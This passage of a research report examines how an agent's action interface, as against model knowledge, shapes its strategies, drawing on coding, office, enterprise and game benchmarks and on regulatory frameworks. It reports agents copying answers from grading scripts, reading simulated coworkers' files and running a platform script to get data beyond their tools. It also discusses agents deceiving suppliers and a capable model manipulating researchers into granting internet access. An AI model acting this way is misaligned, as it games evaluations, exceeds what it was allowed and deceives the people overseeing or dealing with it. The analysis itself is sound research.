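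GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed a similar pattern. In July, it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving the reasoning and condensing old context tripled the score. With both changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

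Memory is hard to classify as either knowledge or interface. What Astra learns about a game while playing isn't model knowledge, because it doesn't come from training. Stored results are part of composition, so a harness that preserves more of them lets the agent combine its actions better. But the Standard harness already allowed notes, and every winning sequence of keys and clicks was available on both harnesses. The better memory probably helped mainly by reducing the effort Astra spent rediscovering what it had already worked out.

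The difference between models is easier to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra played through the same few inputs, with harnesses that supplied no strategies for the games. Astra's much higher score on the foundation's own harness must come largely from the model itself. ARC Prize found that Astra reduced unfamiliar games to compact rules, using its own shorthand for objects, positions and plans. At the maximum setting with the better memory, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

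Some of this ability may be familiarity with the format. The ARC Prize Foundation had found signs that another model, Gemini 3, had learned from the foundation's earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 used their colour numbering although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation tries to prevent this by testing models on hidden games that differ from the public ones. Even so, developers could have trained Astra on similar games, and the benchmark can't distinguish that from a more general improvement.

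People can also put knowledge into a harness. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The researchers had designed the harness around a few public games, and its strategies evidently suited the first game but not the second.

None of this let a model do anything outside the games. In one additional test, Astra could write and run code in a sandbox. It wrote maze solvers, models of the games and planning programs, which helped it choose its moves, but it could still act in the games only through keys and clicks.

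Because the games are closed, the foundation can analyse them in a way that would be impossible for the internet. It represents a level as a graph, with possible states as points and inputs as arrows between them. A program explores the graph and merges routes that lead to the same state. Even when the graph is too large to explore fully, the program can calculate limits on a random player's chance of winning. The foundation also runs a million random steps to look for crashes and other faults, which partially checks for differences between the declared and effective interfaces.

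A closed game can still contain strategies that its designers didn't foresee. The foundation limits the credit a player gets for beating the human baseline, partly in case an AI system finds an exploit that, for example, wins a level in two actions when people need 20. Such an exploit would have no effect beyond winning the level.

### Text that people read

In the Standard harness, Astra can write almost anything in its notes. This doesn't give it more ways to act, because only Astra reads them, on later turns. The same text would have very different consequences if a person read it.

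An email tool is a single item on the menu, with fields for the recipient, the subject and the message. What the recipients can do matters more than the number of possible messages, discussed above. An agent with no tool for transferring money, signing a contract, unlocking a door or running a program can email someone who is able to do it and ask them to.

The recipients of an agent's messages can also combine actions for it. The request "If the delivery is late, cancel the order" contains a condition, and "send me the figures every Monday" contains a loop. An agent that can't schedule an action or store a file can ask someone else to do it. A helpful colleague can then carry out instructions that the agent's own tools can't, much as a rented computer gives the agent an interpreter it didn't have before.

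The robots in *Code as Policies* had a simple version of this channel, a function called "say" that spoke any text the model supplied. Liang and colleagues used it to let a robot explain why it had stopped moving. The same function would let a kitchen robot ask someone to open a jar that the robot can't open. It would also restore the strategy that SayCan's menu excluded, because a robot that can't call a cleaner could ask a person to call one.

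In Vending-Bench, a benchmark from the company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine and orders stock by emailing suppliers. The tool menu includes sending email but doesn't list the ways the agent might use it to make more money. The agent could ask for a discount, offer a long-term contract, claim that a competitor is cheaper or ask to pay next month, all without anyone adding these strategies to the menu. The suppliers are simulated, so a false claim about a competitor affects only the simulation, but the same message to a real company could change what that company does.

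People can substitute for tools an agent lacks, but they can also refuse its requests. A supplier may ignore a message from a stranger, and a careful accountant won't transfer money just because an email requests it. What an agent can do through email therefore depends on whom it can contact, what those people have the authority to do and how readily they trust it. These limits come from the recipients, and the deployer may know very little about them. They can also change if the agent builds trust over many messages.

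Knowledge matters a great deal here because real people would soon stop reading a random typist's messages. A language model has learned how people ask for things and what usually convinces them, so it may need only a few messages to persuade someone.

A deployer can close much of this channel by replacing the free text with a form. If an agent can order any of 20 products in quantities from 1 to 100, it has 2,000 possible orders, and a supplier's ordering system can process them without anyone reading a message. The agent can still order badly, but it can't invent a rival offer. A list of approved addresses is a weaker restriction because it doesn't control what recipients do with the text, and they can forward it to someone who isn't on the list. Having a person approve every message catches some problems, but the text might influence that person too.

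### An agent that sets its own tasks

Files also give an agent a place to write free text. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) studied an agent whose main tools could read, write and list files. It used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and kept notes in a file that persisted between runs. If the user didn't give it a task, it had to invent one, try to solve it and record what happened.

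These tools were enough for some fairly complex behaviour. The agent could open a file containing a task, solve it and write the answer to another file. When asked to predict the user's next question, it looked through the directory, found the program that was running it, found a list of questions in that program and returned the next one. It could also use information it had saved in earlier runs.

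When the agent chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that checked for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to patterns in the model's training data. The agent also repeated tasks because it sometimes failed to record that it had finished them. When the prompt encouraged it to explore, it often got stuck reading the same files. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers told it to save the task, the action and the outcome together.

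The study describes examples and doesn't report success rates. The model was small even for 2025, so a stronger one might well choose more varied tasks. But the repetition is evidence against judging an agent's behaviour from its interface alone. The agent had far more options than it used, and its training led it to choose the small exercises that programmers commonly write.

The interface was also more open than a list of three file tools, because the agent acted by writing code that the harness executed. The agent worked in the same directory as its own program, so a sufficiently permissive file-writing tool could have let it change that program. Nachkov and colleagues don't report that it did. Even without code execution, writing a file can have large effects if another program reads the file as instructions, whereas a file that only the agent reads works only as memory.

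### Which menus set a limit

To find out whether a menu limits an agent, we need to trace each input to whatever acts on it:

| Menu | What the agent supplies | What acts on it | Limit on the strategy space |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan's skills | A choice from the list | Trained robot skills | Firm, if the skills behave as described |
| ARC-AGI-3's inputs | A key or a cell | A game with fixed rules | Firm, if the game software has no serious flaw |
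| Programs over robot functions, without speech | Code | The supplied functions | Unlimited programs, but limited reach if the code check works |
| File tools | Any text | The agent and any program that uses the files | Depends on those programs |
| Email or speech | Any text | People | No firm limit from the menu itself |

The first two menus limit what agents can achieve, however much they know. A better model gets closer to the limit, as Astra did, but can't pass it unless the skills or the game has a flaw. A deployer can't hope to list every robot program, but can work out what the robot can reach by examining the supplied functions.

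To know what an agent could bring about by email, the deployer would have to look beyond the tool to what every recipient could do and might agree to do, and then to what the people those recipients contact might do. In this sense, a menu with one email tool can be much more open than a list of 551 robot skills.

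## Experiments that change the interface and keep the model

To test what the interface contributes, researchers can give one language model the same tasks several times and change only its means of action. This is better than comparing a kitchen robot with 551 skills to an agent with one email tool, because those differ in too many other ways. What the model learned in training stays constant, so any difference in results that isn't due to chance must come from what the interface allows or from how well training prepared the model for that interface.

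### The same tools, called through code

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. It tested 17 language models on 82 tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing, using a set of tools written for each area. In one condition, named CodeAct, a model called the tools by writing Python. In the other two, it filled in a fixed format, either JSON (a standard notation for structured data) or a line of text. Each model had at most ten turns per task and saw no worked examples.

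The tools were the same in all three conditions, so Python mainly added a way to combine them. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest flight from any of six cities. With a fixed format, it makes six calls and reads six results, whereas with Python it can loop over the cities, store the prices and print the lowest.

GPT-4-1106, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, did far better with code. Llama-2-7b, a small open model, did slightly worse:

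| | Better fixed format | Code | Effect of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.4% | 0.0% | −2.4 points |
| GPT-4-1106 | 53.7% | 74.4% | +20.7 points |
| Effect of the better model | +51.3 points | +74.4 points | |

Code raised the score of the model that could write working programs by 20.7 points and lowered the score of the model that couldn't by 2.4, a difference of 23.1 points. Statisticians call this an interaction. Because the effect of code depended on the model, we can't treat the contributions of the model and the interface as separate or say that code adds a fixed number of points.

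Llama's loss is only two tasks out of 82, so it could easily be chance, and a model that fails almost everything has little room to get worse. Claude Instant 1 gives better evidence that code can hurt, since it solved 20.7% of the tasks with code and 31.7% with JSON, a difference of nine tasks. For 12 of the 17 models, code came first or tied for first.

Another test in the same paper required only one tool call at a time, so there were no calls to combine. GPT-4-1106 then got 76.7% right with code and 82.7% with JSON. Its large gain with code on the longer tasks therefore probably came from combining calls, not from being more familiar with Python than with JSON.

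### Tools that contain their makers' knowledge

The results for DynaSaur, the agent that writes Python and can save its functions, look much worse for open interfaces. Nguyen and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require an assistant to search the web and read files. The agent answered 21.8% of the questions correctly with only the code it wrote for itself, and 35.2% with only tools that people had made. Its score rose to 38.8% with both, and to 41.8% when it could also save its own functions.

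Adding human-made tools raised the score by 17.0 points when the agent could already write code, while adding code raised it by only 3.6 when the agent already had the tools. The size of the strategy space can't explain this difference, because an agent that can write any Python program could in principle write most such tools itself. The condition with code alone therefore allowed more strategies than you would expect from its score.

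The likely explanation is that ready-made tools, like the robots' ready-made skills, contain some of their makers' knowledge. For example, a model can get the text of a web page in one call if it has a tool for reading pages, but otherwise it has to write a working program to do so.

Giving an agent more tools can widen what it can do, but it can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. To separate these effects, an experiment needs to compare interfaces that differ in one respect at a time.

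### Five interfaces for office work

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, came closer to this with two recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Bash is a widely used command shell. Each model attempted the same tasks through five interfaces:

- **Typed tools:** a fixed catalogue of tools, called one at a time.
- **Restricted programs:** Python programs that can call the tools in the same catalogue but have no other way to act.
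- **Shell:** a Bash shell and nothing else.
- **Shell and typed tools:** both of these together.
- **Shell and saved tools:** a shell with a directory where the agent can keep programs it has written and use them on later tasks.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with a chat service, a file store, a code repository and a project tracker. GPT-5 plays the coworkers. One of its 174 tasks is to screen résumés in the file store against hiring requirements that appear in the chat. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, most of which ask for a written answer based on a set of files. Both benchmarks give partial credit, and these are the average scores:

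| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Restricted programs | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell and saved tools | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

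Restricted programs let the agent combine the typed tools by looping over calls, testing a result and passing it to another tool, but the agent still can't affect anything that the tools can't. Averaged over both models, restricted programs raised the score on TheAgentCompany by 3.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.2). Opus 4.8 gained 8.0 points and GPT-5.5 lost 0.2. On APEX-Agents, the average fell by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

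A shell also allows composition, but it adds new primitive actions and wider reach. The agent can run programs, use any command on the machine and send requests that no tool in the catalogue supports. Compared with restricted programs, the shell raised the average score by 21.2 points on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 on APEX-Agents. For these models and tasks, composition alone added little or nothing, and most of the improvement came from the new actions and wider reach.

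The experiment may underestimate the benefit of composing tool calls. The agents made only about two calls per restricted program, so they hardly used their freedom to combine them. On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of these programs ran successfully, compared with 93.3% of individual tool calls. Mak and colleagues suggest that coordinating several calls in one program, and handling failures partway through, may be difficult for the models. A model with more practice at this might benefit more from composition.

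Being able to combine operations may also help more when an agent has more operations to combine. In the shell, 94.3% of the agents' calls on TheAgentCompany combined operations in some way, for example by sending the output of one command to another. None of the five interfaces offered the shell's range of actions without the ability to combine commands, so the results don't show how much of the shell's advantage would remain if the agent had to issue every command separately.

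Adding ready-made tools to an interface that accepted code didn't help these models, although it had helped GPT-4o on GAIA. The average score fell by 0.6 points on one benchmark and 0.2 on the other, and both changes could be chance. Newer models may know enough to do without the tools, but GAIA has different tasks and tools, so this comparison is only suggestive. Saving tools for later tasks didn't raise the average scores either, although Opus 4.8 saved 21 tools it wrote on TheAgentCompany and reused 12 of them.

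### How complete was the catalogue?

The shell's advantage depends on the tools it is compared with, because a sufficiently poor set would make any shell look good. TheAgentCompany has no standard tool catalogue for language models, so Mak and colleagues built one with 60 tools. Fifty-four operate the four services, and six read, list and write files in the agent's workspace. The catalogue covers operations that matter for the tasks, but not everything the services can do.

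The catalogue has no tool that runs code, so an agent can submit a program to the code repository but can't test it first. A human programmer who couldn't test code would also make more mistakes. Software engineering showed the largest gap between the interfaces, and the inability to run code probably explains a good part of it. The catalogue's builders couldn't easily have fixed this, because a tool that runs arbitrary code is practically a shell.

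The programs that agents saved give some idea of what else was missing. Mak and colleagues list the 15 most used on TheAgentCompany. Ten of them roughly duplicated tools already in the catalogue, such as those for reading chat messages or fetching files. The other five extracted text from PDFs, recognised text in scanned PDFs, turned PDF pages into images, created OpenDocument files and checked passwords. These five made up only 28 of the 378 recorded uses. The catalogue therefore seems to have covered most of the operations that agents repeated often, although a command that an agent needed only once wouldn't appear on this list.

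The shell's advantage was much smaller on APEX-Agents, which came with its own 20 tools, many of them broad enough to perform a range of actions in one application. The smaller gap can't be credited to better tools alone, because agents on every interface failed mostly by missing a requirement, misapplying a professional rule or giving a wrong number. A shell doesn't help much when an agent has every document it needs but misreads a contract, and in corporate law, agents scored about the same on all five interfaces.

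### One web request instead of a shell

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested an interface with wide reach but hardly any composition, close to the one missing from the office experiment. They used 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software projects and ERPNext for managing a company's records. Typical tasks include ordering an iPad and updating a group of records.

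One agent had a fixed set of tools from a publicly available catalogue for each platform. Another had a terminal for running shell commands, and a third had a web browser. A fourth had only one tool, which sent a web request to the platform and returned the response. The model chose the type of request, the address and the contents, and the tool added the login details. This agent couldn't run code or store files, and it had to make a separate call for each request.

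| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| One web-request tool | 73.5% | 79.2% |
| Terminal | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Browser | 72.2% | 79.9% |

The single web-request tool outperformed the fixed tools and matched the terminal, at less than a third of the terminal's cost. Its small lead over the terminal is well within chance. The terminal agent had a complete shell but mostly used it to send web requests too. When Bechard and colleagues examined Sonnet 4.6's work on ServiceNow, 97.3% of its calls ran the web-request command "curl".

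Mak's group saw little improvement when they added composition without reach, while Bechard's group saw nearly all of the improvement when they added reach with hardly any composition. This suggests that open interfaces help on such tasks mainly because of reach rather than computation. The browser result is consistent with this. Clicking buttons and writing web requests are very different primitive actions, but they reach roughly the same records, and their success rates were about the same.

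This conclusion may not hold for all tasks, because most of the tasks tested needed only a few requests to one platform. Bechard and colleagues expect a shell to help more when an agent has to filter a large table or make the same change to dozens of records, because a script can do that in one call. The web-request tool also gave the agent both a new primitive action and wider reach, so the experiment can't separate their effects. That reach was still limited to one platform and to what the agent's account was permitted to do.

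The number of tools was a poor guide to how open an interface was. With ServiceNow's 83 narrow tools, Sonnet 4.6 completed 11.5% of the tasks, compared with 73.6% in the terminal. With ERPNext's seven tools, which could create, read and update any type of record, it completed 55.6%, compared with 67.6% in the terminal.

A catalogue may have no tool for a task, as with 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. When Bechard and colleagues excluded such tasks on all three platforms, Sonnet 4.6's success rate with fixed tools rose to 51.6%, compared with 72.7% for the terminal. Much of the remaining gap arose because existing tools had too few fields. For example, a tool for reporting an incident might accept a handful of details, while the platform accepts dozens.

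The agent sometimes got past the declared limits of these catalogues. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with fixed tools stored a script on the platform and had the platform run it, which gave the agent data that no tool was supposed to provide. The platform served the same purpose as the rented computer in the earlier example.

### How much credit goes to the model?

Bechard and colleagues also tested two smaller open models, so we can check whether the interaction from the CodeAct experiment still appears with newer systems. Gemma-4-31B completed 23.4% of the tasks with fixed tools and 46.1% with a terminal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, completed 37.1% with fixed tools and 77.5% with a terminal.

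The terminal added 22.7 points for the weaker model and 40.4 for the stronger one. Unlike code in the older experiment, it helped both models, but it again helped the stronger one more. Switching to the stronger model added 13.7 points with fixed tools and 31.4 with a terminal. With fixed tools, many tasks were impossible however much the model knew.

Going from Gemma with fixed tools to Gemini with a terminal raises success by 54.1 points. Replacing the fixed tools with a terminal accounts for 22.7 of those points if it is done first, with Gemma, and 40.4 if it is done after the switch to Gemini. Neither order is more correct, so these results don't give a single figure for how much of an agent's success comes from its interface. Each change adds more when the other has already been made.

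In tasks that used ServiceNow's impersonation feature, the terminal agent had the means to act but not the knowledge. Impersonation lets an administrator act as another user, and an agent with a browser can turn it on in two clicks. The terminal agent sent a request to what looked like the right address and received a reply indicating success, but nothing changed. ServiceNow tracks impersonation in cookies, small pieces of data that a browser stores and sends back automatically. A terminal agent could have saved and resent the cookies itself, but none of the agents worked this out, and the terminal agent failed all of these tasks.

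Giving terminal agents the official documentation made little difference overall. Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 72.7% to 71.8%, and Opus 4.6's rose from 78.7% to 79.2%. The clearest benefit was on ERPNext, where Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.7 points. ERPNext is the least common of the three platforms, so the models may already have learned most of what they needed about the other two in training. Bechard and colleagues note that how each platform's documentation is organised could also explain the pattern. On ServiceNow, Sonnet 4.6 did 6.3 points worse with the documentation, because it used many of its calls to read it.

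### When ready-made tools help

Adding typed tools to a shell made no clear difference for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but both are strong models with a lot of practice using shells. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models of different strength, using Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3.

One condition gave each model a shell and seven ready-made tools for reading, editing and searching files and fetching web pages. The other removed the seven tools and left the shell. A shell can already read, edit and search files, so the two conditions allow nearly the same strategies. What changes is how much work the model has to do to carry them out. The tasks were 500 software problems from SWE-Bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1:

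| Model | SWE-Bench, with tools | SWE-Bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, with tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

Within the Nemotron family, the tools helped the smallest model a great deal, while the largest did slightly better without them. Working without the tools also cut the largest model's cost on SWE-Bench by about half, because it combined several operations into one command. This resembles the robot experiment, in which a menu of skills helped a weak model and limited a strong one. The differences for the 120B model and the improvements on Terminal-Bench are small enough that they could be due to chance.

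Mistral lost 23.2 points on SWE-Bench without the tools but did somewhat better without them on Terminal-Bench, so its results don't fit a simple rule about strong and weak models. Almost a third of its shell-only attempts on SWE-Bench ended before it had edited any files, compared with 1.2% when it had the tools. When it had a choice, it used the shell for 40% of its actions on SWE-Bench and 72% on Terminal-Bench. Apparently it was good at the shell work Terminal-Bench requires but relied on the tools for editing large codebases.

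The smallest Nemotron model failed because it kept calling tools it had learned about in training, even though the harness no longer offered them. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only attempts ended after such calls. Its knowledge of these tools hurt its performance. The shell could have done the same jobs if the model had written them as commands.

Fan and colleagues caution that the tools came with extra support, including automatic error checks after an edit, so their results apply to the complete interface and not just to the list of tools. Even so, removing some largely redundant tools cut one model's success by more than half, although most of its strategies were still available. A drop in success after an interface change is therefore weak evidence that the agent has fewer strategies.

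### The same actions in two formats

The interface can matter even when the available actions stay the same. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) presented the actions available in three simulated environments in two formats. In one, the model chose a named tool and filled in its fields, and in the other, it typed a command with the same information. In both cases, the same software then checked and carried out the action.

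The study tested six models on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Qwen3-14B completed 20.1% of the household tasks with the tool format and 56.7% with the command format, a difference of 36.6 points. On the shopping tasks, it scored higher with the tool format (64.4%) than with the command format (59.5%). The format made much less difference for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, one of the stronger models tested, whose scores differed by 3.8, 0.5 and 2.2 points in the three environments.

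Mak's group found that restricted programs raised the average score by 3.5 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 1.5 on the other. A change of format alone can have effects that large, even for a fairly strong model, so we can't be confident that composition caused these changes. The shell's 21.2-point advantage on TheAgentCompany is much harder to attribute to format. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may be especially familiar with shells, but in Bechard's experiment an agent with no shell did just as well as one with a terminal.

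Some of the difference between formats came from sensible actions that the model worded badly. Shi and colleagues wrote a controller that keeps the model's chosen action and, if the wording fails, prompts the model to correct only the wording. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the controller raised the score by 0.8 to 9.0 points in every environment and both formats.

The format also changed which actions the models chose. Shi and colleagues compared 2,004 pairs of attempts that used the same model and task but different formats. They found that 94.3% of the pairs diverged, usually early and most often because the model chose a different action. This figure needs a comparison with pairs that use the same format, because a model that picks its words partly at random can also take a different route on a second attempt. It does show how much two attempts can differ even when a benchmark might record both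 as successes.

### What success rates leave out

All these experiments measure how well agents do at tasks that someone else chose. Success at those tasks is an imperfect guide to the range of strategies an agent has, which is the subject of this report. An agent can score 100% by using the same method on every task, or score zero after finding twenty ingenious methods that almost work.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found a case in which success and the use of an available strategy moved in opposite directions. They placed the complete solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, they put it in a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as managing email, they provided a command described as returning the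 full solution.

The agents usually found the solution but often didn't use it. On Terminal-Bench, three models came across it in 79–81% of attempts but opened, ran or otherwise used it in only 37–50%. In 97.5% of attempts on AppWorld, the open model gpt-oss-120b saw a description saying that a single command would work, but it used the command in only 0.5%.

Suspicion of a trap does not seem to be why the agents ignored the file. Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the reasoning in attempts where the agent saw the solution and left it alone, and that model found no cases of suspicion. Usually the reasoning never mentioned the file. When the researchers put the solution directly into the instructions, the agents used it much more often, so they were able to understand it.

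On SWE-Bench Verified, the researchers then added a file-editing tool to the shell. In all four combinations of model and harness, the agents solved more tasks but became less likely to use a solution they had found. The editor hardly changes what an agent can do, because a shell can edit files too. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing straight away and examine their surroundings less. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would miss the drop in the use of found solutions and wrongly conclude that the editor had opened up new possibilities.

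These were not the most capable models available in 2026, and agents don't always ignore shortcuts. While preparing their office experiment, Mak and colleagues noticed that agents with a shell sometimes copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts. Some read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. The researchers then blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the files. This was necessary for a fair test of office work, but the published scores therefore exclude the strategies most relevant to whether a shell lets agents do things nobody planned for.

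Agents with similar success rates can also differ in which tasks they can solve. With Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent completed 73.6% of the ServiceNow tasks and the browser agent 72.4%. But the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and failed 51 that the browser agent solved. An agent that always picked the better interface would have completed 89.1%. Some of this difference is luck, because the same agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, but the impersonation tasks show that some of it comes from the interface.

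The measure pass@k comes a little closer to counting strategies. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. Engländer and colleagues compared one model after two kinds of extra training. After narrow training on AppWorld's own tasks, it solved 44.2% of AppWorld tasks in one attempt and 65.8% within ten. After broader training on command-line tasks, it solved 34.5% in one attempt but 69.0% within ten. They interpret this to suggest that narrow training reduces the range of solutions a model explores.

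Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, can rise without any variety in strategy. Suppose one agent always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 40%. Another agent has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its pass@10 is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. The second agent might be trying ten different strategies or repeating one unreliable strategy.

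A direct test would give one model several interfaces, run it many times on each task and count the different strategies it used, including the ones that failed. None of the seven studies that varied the interface did this. The hard part is deciding when two attempts use the same strategy. Shi and colleagues treat two actions as the same if they perform the same operation with equivalent inputs, regardless of wording. This rule works in a simulated household with a fixed list of operations. In a shell, two scripts may do the same thing without sharing any commands, or do very different things because one file name differs, so someone would have to judge what each script was meant to achieve.

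## What the answer means for classifying and regulating agents

Companies and governments already have to decide which agents need supervision and who is responsible for them. Those decisions depend partly on where an agent's range of strategies comes from, but nobody has counted the strategies that an agent gains with a new interface.

If an agent's open-ended range of strategies comes from its interface, the range belongs to a particular deployment. A company that connects a model to a shell creates an open-ended agent, and it can undo this by removing the shell. The same model could be harmless at one company and need close supervision at another, so a regulator would inspect deployments. If the range comes from knowledge, it belongs to the model, and every copy has it, including copies that people have downloaded or stolen. A regulator would therefore have to act before the model's release.

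### Three kinds of capability

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, offer a way to keep these possibilities apart. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, and they trace an AI system's effects on the world back to causes that auditors can examine. One of these causes is the system's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Affordances are close to what we have called the action interface, though they also include how many people use the system. The framework then defines three kinds of capability:

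- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do if someone gave it whatever affordances it needed.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities** are its contextual capabilities plus what it could do with any further affordances it could obtain from its current situation.

A chatbot that is saved on a disk but that nobody has loaded has the absolute capability to chat, but not the contextual or reachable capability. A model that can't add two six-digit numbers by itself but can browse the web has the reachable capability to add them, because it can find an online calculator.

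Sharkey and colleagues count behaviour as a capability only if it could be useful to the system or its user. The random typist therefore has hardly any contextual capabilities, even though its shell gives it a vast strategy space. Contextual capabilities require both knowledge and an interface. Wider affordances increase the contextual and reachable capabilities but don't change the absolute ones. Training on a fixed body of text does roughly the opposite, because the model may learn a great deal but can still only predict text.

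The framework applies to whole systems, including the prompt and any database the model draws on. If a company puts the manual for a hacking tool into the prompt, the system may gain absolute capabilities even though the model hasn't changed. We would not call the manual model knowledge, because the model didn't learn it in training, but an auditor would still want to know about it.

### One model in three deployments

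Suppose a company that sells spare parts uses one model in three ways. In the first, the model chats with an employee and has no tools. In the second, it can only fill in an order form like the one described earlier, and nobody reads anything else it writes. In the third, it has a shell with internet access.

| Deployment | Absolute capabilities | Contextual capabilities | Reachable capabilities |
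|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The same in all three | Writing any text to one employee | Whatever the employee might do or give it access to |
| Order form | The same in all three | 2,000 possible orders | Little more, unless the ordering software has a flaw |
| Shell with internet | The same in all three | Running programs and contacting other computers | Whatever it could do with new accounts, rented computers and people's help |

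A rule based only on absolute capabilities would treat these deployments alike, and one based on the number of tools would rank chat as the safest because it has none. Yet the chat deployment may well have more reachable capabilities than the order form, because the employee can run a program the model has written, pass on a message or give the model more tools. With the order form, the model has nobody to persuade to do these things. Sharkey and colleagues describe a dangerous system whose only connection to the world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. If it is capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access.

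How much the employee adds depends on the model, since a less persuasive one would get less help, so a description of an agent's interface isn't enough to tell us what the agent could do. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a behavioural test can show that a system has a capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. They hope researchers will eventually be able to identify a model's capabilities from its internal workings, but they considered the methods available at the time inadequate.

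### What other classifications measure

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, it also decides which step comes next and when to stop, but people still decide which functions exist. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and the paper's table lists only the system as being in control.

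Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face give a security argument for drawing the line there. Developers control the code available to agents at the first four levels, so they can block communication with third parties, for example. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that its developers didn't foresee.

The scale measures composition much better than reach. In the office experiment by Mak and colleagues, agents with restricted Python programs and agents with a shell would both be at the highest level because both wrote and ran new code, but the shell reached much further. In the experiment by Bechard and colleagues, the agent that could only send web requests would be one level below the agent with a terminal, but the two did equally well. Elsewhere in their paper, Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond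 predefined constraints". This definition would exclude an agent in a sealed interpreter and seems a better criterion than the one in the table.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four separate scales, for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Two of them bear directly on our question. Efficacy, from E.0 to E.5, combines how much control an agent has over its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Limited control earns E.1 in a simulation, E.2 where people have to carry out the agent's suggestions and E.3 in the physical world. Near-complete control earns E.3, E.4 and E.5 respectively. Generality, from G.0 to G.5, is the range of tasks an agent can do well. They rate four systems as follows:

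| System | Efficacy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | E.1 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | E.2 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | E.3 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | E.4 | G.2 |

The car affects the world more than ChatGPT-3.5 does but can do fewer kinds of task, so an agent's effect on the world and its range of tasks can vary separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that one model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment. They suggest empowerment for measuring an agent's control. Their environment scale can distinguish an agent that switches a lamp from one that deletes hospital records, which empowerment does not do.

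An agent's efficacy rating roughly follows its interface, but its generality rating doesn't depend on knowledge alone, since even a very knowledgeable model can do only one kind of task if its interface only lets it play chess. The ratings are also judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe them as heuristics. For example, an agent that deletes a company's database is hard to place on their environment scale, because it is not in a simulation, doesn't need a person to act for it and doesn't handle physical objects.

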